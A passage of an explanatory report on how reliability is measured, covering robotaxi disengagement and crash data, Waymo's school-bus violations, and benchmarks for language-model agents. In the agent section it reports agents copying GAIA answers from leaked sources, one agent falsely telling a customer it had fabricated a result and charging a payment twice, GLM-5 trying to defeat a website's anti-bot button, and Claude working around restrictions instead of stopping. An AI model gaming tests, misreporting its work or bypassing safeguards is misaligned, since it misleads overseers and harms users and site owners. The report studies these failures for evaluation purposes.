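The expert also assigned each event a main cause.

| Main cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | The system lost track of an object that was still there (8) or misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | The van got stuck behind vehicles standing in its lane (6) or met traffic hidden behind another vehicle (2) |
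| Test driver | 6 | The driver took over unnecessarily |
| Hardware | 3 | The software lost its connection to the van's controls |
| Localization | 1 | The van's estimate of its own position drifted by about two metres |

Going by the descriptions, 17 of the 30 events involved no immediate danger. Six were unnecessary takeovers, eight were deadlocks, and in three the van misread a red light. Counting only the other 13 would raise the distance per disengagement from 7.9 km to about 18 km, with no change in how the van drove. Two of those 13 were hardware failures in the middle of a turn that nearly sent the van off the road. California's data would have counted each of them as one disengagement, the same as a nervous driver braking early.

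Seegert and colleagues also counted how often the van passed a traffic light, so they could calculate a success rate for this one class. The van passed 312 of 316 lights without a disengagement, or 98.7%. The full route has 13 lights, so if the errors are independent, about 15% of full trips would include a disengagement at a light.

The planning software could not reliably distinguish parked cars from cars waiting in a queue, and six deadlocks on the last stretch of the route suggest a serious weakness. But there is no count of how many vehicles the van met blocking its lane, so nobody can tell whether it failed every time or got past most of them. The test also used a single route, and the severity levels depend on the expert's judgement. The test is a good model for recording failures, but 236 km is far too short to learn much about rare ones.

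### The case against the reports, and for them

Companies objected to the reports for years, and in the consultation on the 2026 rules the industry was united against expanding them. According to the California DMV, the main argument is that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons and so have little to do with safety. The industry has an obvious interest in publishing less, but the 86% figure and the six unnecessary takeovers in Germany support its argument. Ranking companies by miles per disengagement could also give them a reason to discourage drivers from taking over when in doubt.

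The best argument for the reports was that outsiders had little other data. Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. Because every permit holder had to file, the reports included companies that would never have volunteered a bad number. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to commercial service, which was still exempt in February 2026.

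Precautionary takeovers are also useful to engineers. If test drivers take over at nearly every school bus, they have probably learned not to trust the car there. The old reports lost this information because they used stock phrases that rarely included what the driver had seen. Better descriptions could have fixed that without dropping the precautionary cases.

### What replaced them in 2026

California made companies describe events in more detail but narrowed which events they must report. The DMV proposed the change in a December 2025 draft, covered in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, and kept it in the final regulations. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on April 28, 2026. The regulations also changed the permit stages and the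 safety evidence companies must submit, which a later section covers.

According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the new reporting starts 120 days after the regulations take effect. If they took effect on the day of the announcement, it started on August 26, 2026. The last annual reports ended in November 2025, so neither system appears to cover the roughly nine months in between.

Companies testing with a driver now report monthly on each takeover prompted by a system failure. For each one, they must give the time, coordinates and a cause from a set list that includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, along with a description that a non-technical person can understand. They must report every such failure whatever a simulation predicts, so they can no longer use simulations to filter out failures, as Waymo did with disengagements.

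Companies testing without a driver report immobilizations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it. These reports include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Both groups also report their miles and any hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. For hard braking, they must name the type of object the system identified as the reason for braking.

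The new rules also cover commercial service. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies with deployment permits must report system failures, immobilizations and miles, but not hard braking. Previously, the DMV learned of stranded robotaxis only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. It is unclear how many of these stops Waymo would have to report today, because a car that waits and then drives on by itself does not count as an immobilization.

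A bigger uncertainty is what counts as a system failure. The California DMV defines a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases where performance is "degraded or inhibited." A car that has never learned to recognize a stopped school bus may have no malfunction in the ordinary sense, because every component is working as designed. Khan and colleagues summarize a study of the 2021 disengagement reports in which 69% of disengagements came from limits in what the system could do, such as missing an object, and only 14% came from faults. A company that reads "malfunction" narrowly could therefore leave out most of the failures that the old reports counted.

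The coordinates and times should still make it easier to find clusters, such as repeated failures outside one school at the end of the day. But companies report only total miles, not how often their cars handled each situation correctly. An analyst could count the failures at construction sites but couldn't tell whether the cars failed at one site in a thousand or at every one.

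## How can robotaxis crash less than human drivers and still fail around school buses?

Commercial robotaxi trips were missing from California's disengagement reports, but crash reports cover them. Companies that run automated cars on US roads must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles with no human behind the wheel. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

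### What the crash record averages over

The 95% figure is based on a small number of crashes. Waymo's published rates imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 at the human benchmark rate. The counts are larger for crashes causing any injury, about 182 compared with 1,023. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that go unreported to police, but does not adjust the benchmark for serious injuries.

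The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. But even if its crash rate were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

The 82% average hides large differences between types of crash. These are some of the types in Waymo's breakdown.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
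|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. Without them, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 89% instead of 82%. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not separate crashes where a Waymo hit the car ahead from those where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

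The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. It was 84% in Austin and 87% in Atlanta, and Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in either city. These are the two cities where schools reported its cars for passing stopped school buses.

### The Atlanta video and the Austin cameras

All US states require drivers in both directions to stop when a school bus stops on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from its side.

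On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after video of the incident appeared in the media. Its table of known incidents listed one media report and no reports from Waymo. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

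Austin had much better records. Its school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By November 20, 2025, the district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In a letter to Waymo that day, the district described a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road (Austin ISD, 2025).

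In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, attributes the concentration of reports in Austin to the cameras. In Atlanta, by contrast, somebody has to catch the violation as it happens. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations. Waymo has driven about three times as many miles in Los Angeles as in Austin, so either its cars perform much better there or fewer people are recording them.

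### What went wrong in the software

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In a software release dated August 20, 2025, the company changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained how this change caused violations:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
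2. Using the new predictions, the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the bus was still signalling.

Waiting for a school bus and not blocking a bus are both sensible rules, but the software wrongly gave priority to not blocking the bus. A test of whether the car recognizes a school bus and stops for it could easily have missed this defect, because the car often did both before driving on.

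In October, Waymo's engineers found out why the cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17, so all 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software when it filed the recall on December 10. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions.

This defect was probably not the only cause. Austin alone recorded 19 violations by mid-November, at least seven more than the recall accounts for. Atlanta's schools told Blad they had recorded nine since May 2025, when the faulty release did not yet exist. Austin's head of school transportation said that some cars did not stop at all before passing, which does not fit a defect that made stopped or stopping cars drive on too soon.

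### After the fix

The Austin district told Waymo that its software update was not working, because five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when the company had assured the district that the update was in place. But some or all of the cars in those five violations may still have been running the old software. Waymo did not finish the rollout until November 17, and the 19 videos end on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

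The later violations are harder to explain. A Waymo passed a loading bus on December 1. Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in all. Five in about eight weeks is a lower rate than 1.5 a week, though schools were closed for part of that time. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a company statement saying Waymo had seen "material improvement" since the update.

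The violation on January 12, 2026, happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo driving towards a school bus on a wide street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

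After a fourth car had passed, the assistant in Michigan answered "No." The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus without crashing, while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The software stopped the car correctly, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. If the car had waited until the lights stopped flashing, it would have obeyed the law. The November fix addressed a different problem and could not have prevented this. Any success rate for stopped school buses should still count January 12 as a failure, because remote assistance is part of how Waymo's cars decide what to do.

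On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

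The cars clearly kept passing school buses after the fix, but without the total, it is hard to tell how much the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after the fix, so violations could have become much less frequent and still outnumbered the earlier ones. But if NHTSA's count includes Austin's first 19 violations, it must also include at least 20 later ones, far more than the five that the district had announced by mid-January.

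### Why the crash statistics could not show the problem

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something made contact with its car. None of the school-bus violations described above involved a collision, so driving past a stop arm affected the statistics no more than waiting for the children to cross would have.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA learned of the crash from the company the same day and received the required report five days later. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The car may well have driven better than the ones that passed school buses, but the crash data include this collision and not those passes.

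Even a collision with a student would hardly have changed the averages. One more injured pedestrian would have lowered Waymo's reduction in pedestrian injury crashes from about 93% to 91%, and its reduction in all injury crashes by about 0.1 percentage points. If the injury had been serious, the reduction in serious crashes would also have fallen, from 95% to 93%.

The statistics also combine every version of the software. At two million miles a week, the cars drove roughly 17 million miles while the faulty release was in wide use, or about 6% of the 271.3 million. Even if a defect caused crashes for two months, it could therefore have little effect on a crash rate calculated over several years. Koopman also objects that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven with different software and did not predict how the cars would act around school buses.

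The crash record is still good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But it contains almost no information about whether they obey a rule that rarely leads to a crash when broken.

### How often the cars get it right

California's disengagement reports never showed how often cars met a stopped school bus. In a letter of December 3, NHTSA (2025) told Waymo to provide this number for each vehicle. The answer was due on January 20, 2026, but the number is not public. Waymo may already have had it, since the recall report refers to "increased rates" of passing buses and not just to more incidents.

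The closest public estimate of how often Waymo's cars meet school buses comes from its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said they handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly." If that means 2,000 a week nationwide, and Austin's share matches its 8% share of Waymo's miles, the cars would meet about 160 school buses a week there, and 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of about 1%. But Peña did not define an encounter. If only one in ten involved a bus with its stop arm out, the failure rate would be closer to 10%.

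These numbers are guesses, but they make it very unlikely that stopped school buses are a zero-success class, a group of situations in which the system never succeeds. The public record shows that the system failed repeatedly. In a narrower class, where a car with the August software had stopped for a school bus and then calculated that it was blocking the bus, the car may have driven on nearly every time. Waymo has not published how often that situation arose or how often the car stayed stopped.

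### Comparison with human drivers

Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year in the United States. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and all but the Waymo presumably had human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Koopman instead puts Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

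Austin offers the fairest comparison because the same cameras record both Waymo's cars and human drivers. They catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. If Waymo's cars made 1.5 of these a week, they would account for 54 over a school year of about 36 weeks, or just under 0.8% of the total. Waymo would then match human drivers only if its cars made up about 0.8% of the traffic that meets Austin's school buses.

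That seems too high. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a total of roughly as many miles in Austin as 1,800 ordinary cars drive in a year, and a city of about a million people has several hundred thousand cars. Waymo's cars may drive more in neighbourhoods or at hours with more school buses, so this comparison cannot confirm Koopman's factor of ten. But it does suggest that in autumn 2025 they were worse than human drivers around school buses, even though they had far fewer injury crashes in the same city.

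They may have improved since then. In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March. This would be meaningful evidence in Austin, where every bus has a camera, but elsewhere a citation depends on someone noticing the violation and reporting it. Waymo traced the defect back to an event on September 22, 2025, which it found through its own monitoring and which led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

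### The request to stop service at school hours

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides while students were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo on November 24 to ask whether it had stopped, or planned to stop, service during the hours Austin requested.

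Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and declined that request," a district official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo did not give its reasons when Reuters asked for them, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

The crash record is a reasonable argument for refusing to stop the service. In Austin, Waymo's cars had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If average human drivers drove a million of those miles instead, there would be about 2.7 more injury crashes, and some of those drivers would illegally pass school buses too. A reader of Koopman's article asks more generally whether a system that is less safe in a few rare situations might be worth accepting if it prevents many injuries overall.

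But Waymo had options besides running full service and suspending it for more than eight hours a day. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in its cars during those hours or routed the cars around school buses using the apps that track them. A safety driver could have stopped a car from moving off too soon without changing the rest of its driving. Either measure would probably have kept most of the reduction in crashes, so that reduction is a much weaker argument against these measures than against suspending service.

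## What do average scores hide about language-model agents?

People who test a language-model agent choose its tasks and can count every one, whereas outsiders can only guess how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by issuing a refund or filling in a form on a website. One attempt at a task can involve hundreds of actions, but most benchmarks reduce it to a pass or a fail before averaging, which discards some of the information that matters for safety.

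### How a long interaction becomes pass or fail

τ-bench, one of two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used to study the reliability of agents, simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, one language model plays a customer who wants, say, an earlier flight. The agent under test talks to this customer, looks up bookings and changes them, and it has to follow the airline's written policies. At the end, a program compares the booking database with the state it should be in, and the agent passes only if the two match. The other benchmark, GAIA, asks questions that take web browsing, file reading or calculation to answer. The agent passes if its final answer matches the reference answer.

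Neither rule takes into account how the agent reached its result. An agent can pass a τ-bench task after changing a booking without checking the caller's identity, and it can pass a GAIA task by finding the answer key. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which Rabanser's team maintains, agents in many cases went straight to websites hosting copies of GAIA's answers. The test software had also left the answers in a folder that the agents could open. The team has since blocked access to both sources.

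In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) check more of the process. They work at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. Their benchmark has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, each with its own list of checks. These can cover the actions the agent took, the details it entered, the order of its steps, what it told the customer, the final state of the records and anything it was forbidden to do. A language model judges what the agent told the customer, and programs judge the rest. A trial passes only if it passes every check.

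In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed its task of processing a $15.50 payment and telling the customer that the payment had earned 155 loyalty points. But when the simulated customer pressed for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly claimed to have made up the earlier result, and later it ran the whole checkout again. The checks on actions, order and reply all passed. Only the check on the final records caught the duplicate payment, because the customer had 310 points instead of 155.

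Agents fairly often make errors that don't show in their replies. Across the sixteen systems in the main comparison, the judge passed the reply in 650 trials that failed some other check, about a tenth of all trials with a judged reply. Strict scoring catches these errors but scores them all zero, so a duplicate payment lowers the success rate as much as a missing receipt.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, across 144 live websites. The agent uses the real site, but the benchmark's software blocks the final request, so the agent never places the order or sends the application. A language model then grades the attempt as a pass or fail by comparing the record of it with a recording of a person doing the same task.

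This judge agreed with human reviewers on 85% of GPT-5.4's 153 attempts, but that average hides the fact that they never agreed on a pass. The judge passed 10 attempts, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they agreed only on attempts that both marked as failures. The judge did much better on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it agreed with the reviewers on 93% of attempts, including 47 that both passed.

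### Twelve measures besides the success rate

To measure what a success rate leaves out, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, simulated tool failures and changed the data format. Each agent also rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

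| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
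| | Environment | How much survives when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | How much survives when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the outcome, task by task |
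| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are |

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. It excludes safety because good scores elsewhere could offset rare catastrophes.

To score severity, GPT-4o reads the record of each attempt and rates every error from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 get a weight of 0.25, those above 5.5 and up to 8 get 0.5, and anything higher gets 1. If an attempt includes several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is then

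$$1 - (\text{share of tasks with a violation}) \times (\text{average weight of those violations}).$$

Keeping this score separate is sensible, but the score is still an average. An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, always with the worst possible rating, scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, always with the mildest rating.

The weights also understate how much harms differ. The instructions given to GPT-4o put data loss in the top band, exposure of personal information in the middle band and a wrong output in the lowest. Permanently deleting a company's records therefore counts only four times as much as a wrong output, compared with a factor of 1,000 in the example of Systems A and B. GPT-5.5 broke a rule on about 4% of tasks, with an average weight of 0.55, slightly worse than the middle band, yet its safety score is 0.98.

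### What the fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over two years of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

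In Princeton University's current table, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability, and the most reliable agent solves 74.6% of tasks.

The range is narrow partly because of how the score is calculated. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under disruption with its own normal accuracy, so a weak agent can do well on it. One agent that solved only 27.9% of tasks scored 0.95 for robustness. Robustness makes up a third of the total, and every agent scores at least 0.84 on it, so that part had little room to rise. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so accuracy and reliability are more closely related than the conclusion suggests, although we still can't tell from an agent's accuracy where it fails.

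Averaging over the two benchmarks also hides how differently a model performs on each. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The main table combines these into 71.1% and 0.72.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers often summarize repeated attempts with one of two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k tries.

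Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. However many times the first agent tries, it solves 80% of tasks at least once and the same 80% every time. The second has a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of failing a task five times in a row and a 32.8% chance (0.8⁵) of solving it five times in a row.

| | Always solves the same 80% | 80% chance on every task |
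|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |
| Outcome consistency, five runs | 1.00 | about 0.49 |

The last row uses the formula of Rabanser and colleagues. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task, the consistency for that task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2,$$

and the score is the average over tasks. A task with four successes in five gets 0.36. A task with five successes gets 1, and so does a task with five failures. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until readers pointed out the mistake.)

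The agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks therefore gets the better score on both pass^5 and consistency. That ranking makes sense only if someone has already identified those tasks. If nobody has, the agent with the better scores is the more dangerous one when those tasks include the ones where failure does the most harm.

An agent that fails nearly every task will almost inevitably be consistent, and this effect appears in the real scores too. The least accurate agent in Princeton's table solves 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the fifteen agents. GPT-5.5 is more than four times as accurate but has an outcome consistency of 0.71.

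Pass@k is more useful for finding zero-success tasks. With more attempts, the second agent's pass@k approaches 100%, while the first agent's stays at 80% because it never solves the other 20% of tasks. Pass@k is coverage expressed as a share of all tasks. The usual objection is that it makes erratic agents look better than they are. This is true, and an agent that needs five attempts to send a payment correctly may have sent four wrong ones. But a low pass^k could come from either kind of agent, and reporting both numbers makes it possible to tell them apart.

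Banerjee and colleagues ran their benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system, averaged an 85.5% success rate and solved 78.2% of tasks all three times. If every task had the same 85.5% chance of success on every run, it would have solved only about 63% of tasks all three times, so much of the failure recurs on the same tasks.

The published counts also imply that the system failed between 30 and 60 of the 555 tasks, or 5% to 11% of the benchmark, in all three rounds. It solved 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, and 30 tasks changed result between those rounds, so it failed 60 tasks in both. In the first round it solved 464 tasks, including 434 that it solved every time. That leaves 30 other first-round successes, so it solved at most 30 of those 60 tasks in the first round. Three failures do not prove that a task is beyond the system, but the tasks are possible,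 since Banerjee and colleagues confirmed for each one that a reference solution reaches the required result.

### Different leaders for different tasks

ClawBench sorts its tasks into eight groups, and no model leads in all of them. The table gives the five best models' success rates, in percent, overall and in some of the groups.

| Model | All tasks | Work | Software development | Academic | Travel | Pets |
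|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 11.1 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 18.2 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 7.7 | 18.2 |

These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. The variation across task types is more informative. Sonnet 4.6 leads overall but comes last of these five on software development. GLM-5 is the best model on work tasks but failed all 13 travel tasks. Gemini 3 Flash ties for first on travel but failed all 11 pet-related tasks.

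The group scores hide zeros in narrower categories. Neither GLM-5, which led on work tasks, nor Sonnet 4.6 completed any of the eight job-search tasks. But each model attempted each task only once, and a model with a one-in-four chance on every task would fail all eight about 10% of the time.

Some of these zeros probably come from the websites. All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected 40 tasks that every agent failed and found that some of the websites, including job sites such as Indeed and ZipRecruiter, block automated visitors. People completed every task when they recorded the reference attempts. A smarter model would not necessarily get past the blocks, and it is debatable whether it should.

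The same low score can also come from different behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped responding in 131 of its 153 attempts, GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its attempts early, and GLM-5 ran into the 30-minute limit 69 times. An agent that gives up after a few steps has less opportunity to do damage than one that keeps clicking for half an hour.

In CRM-Agent-Bench, overall success rates run from 64.3% to 83.6%, and the top eight systems are within three percentage points of each other. Customer support is the hardest area, with an average of 56.4%, and every system does worse there than it does overall. Muse Glimmer 30B has the highest customer support score, 68.0%, but ranks twelfth on the whole benchmark. The lowest score in any area is GPT-4.1 Nano's 32.0% in customer support. Another model with the same overall score as GPT-4.1 Nano reaches 41.6% in that area.

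GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 tied in the first round with 451 successes and 104 failures each. All three failed on only 34 tasks, but at least one failed on 181. A company choosing among them by success rate would not see that they often failed on different tasks.

Some of that difference is chance. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had different results on 78 tasks, but in a related experiment with other simulated customers, repeat runs of the same model also had different results on about 40 to 53 tasks. So perhaps half of the difference between the two models would also appear between repeat runs of the same model.

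### Forbidden actions and ordinary errors

Most failures in CRM-Agent-Bench are ordinary errors, such as leaving out a required step. To find out how often agents do something they must not do, Banerjee and colleagues use three negative checks:

- **Forbidden actions:** the agent must never call a certain tool, and an attempt counts as a violation even if the software rejects it.
- **Forbidden details:** the agent must not act with certain information, such as another customer's account number.
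- **Protected records:** certain records must be unchanged at the end.

At least one of these negative checks applies to 165 of the 555 tasks. The sixteen systems made 2,640 attempts at those tasks. They passed all the negative checks in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failed attempts, the system failed for some reason other than breaking a prohibition.

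The other 232 attempts broke a prohibition. They make up only 2.6% of the benchmark's 8,880 trials, so they barely affect the average. Where a prohibition applies, however, the violation rate is 8.8%, or about one attempt in eleven, which is high for software with access to customers' accounts.

The count of 232 violations can miss harmful failures and include harmless ones. The duplicate $15.50 payment failed an ordinary check on the final records and was not counted as a violation, while a blocked attempt to use a forbidden tool counts as one even though it changed nothing. The checks also protect only the records that a task names, and only 45 tasks name any, so an agent that damaged another record could pass.

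A good result on the negative checks may also reflect inaction, as with the robots that broke no rules because they never touched anything. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest compliance rate, 95.2%, but it completed only 59.4% of these tasks and used fewer tools per task than any other system. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it failed to act, or because the software didn't offer it the tool at that moment.

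### When the right outcome is to stop

Some tasks require an agent to refuse, wait or report that it lacks information. An agent that is very good at completing other tasks can be bad at these. In BoardSafety, for example, the models rarely identified cases where they had too little information to judge.

Ordinary accuracy scores on factual questions have the same problem. They give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know," so a model loses no points by guessing. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

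If the right outcome is to decline when a model doesn't know the answer, Astra succeeded on 41% of such questions and Gemini 4 Argon on 96%. The set of questions differs between models because it depends on what each one knows. The rate at which a model answers these questions wrongly instead of declining also doesn't measure how many answers it knows. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0% and be useless. A model that knows nearly everything but often guesses when it doesn't know could give fewer wrong answers in total than a cautious model that knows little.

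An agent can't stop at the right moment without some sense of which tasks it is failing. Discrimination measures this by comparing pairs of one success and one failure. The score is how often the agent was more confident about the success, and a coin toss would score 0.5. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can lack this ability. If an agent solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. The fifteen agents in Princeton's table have discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate one solves 80.0% of tasks but scores 0.54, so its stated confidence would barely help separate its failures from its successes.

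Agents also have to recognize when to stop. In one CRM-Agent-Bench task, a customer asks to move $1,000 out of an account that holds $180. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the transfer was valid, told the customer that it could not go through, and moved $50 when the customer corrected the amount. An agent that carried out the $1,000 transfer would have failed the task.

ClawBench gives much less credit for stopping. An agent blocked by a website can pass only if it has completed every earlier step and reached an approved end point. In one attempt, GLM-5 had to apply for an apartment on Zillow, and the site required it to hold down a button to confirm that it was human. GLM-5 correctly identified the button as a defence against automated visitors, then tried to get past it with simulated touches and mouse clicks. It eventually gave up and moved to a different rental site, where it submitted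 nothing.

GLM-5 failed that task, and it would have received the same score if it had stopped at the button and told the user. Most users would surely prefer that it stop, and so would Zillow, but a developer who trains agents to raise this score has no reason to teach them to do so. The behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that in most of the cases it found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

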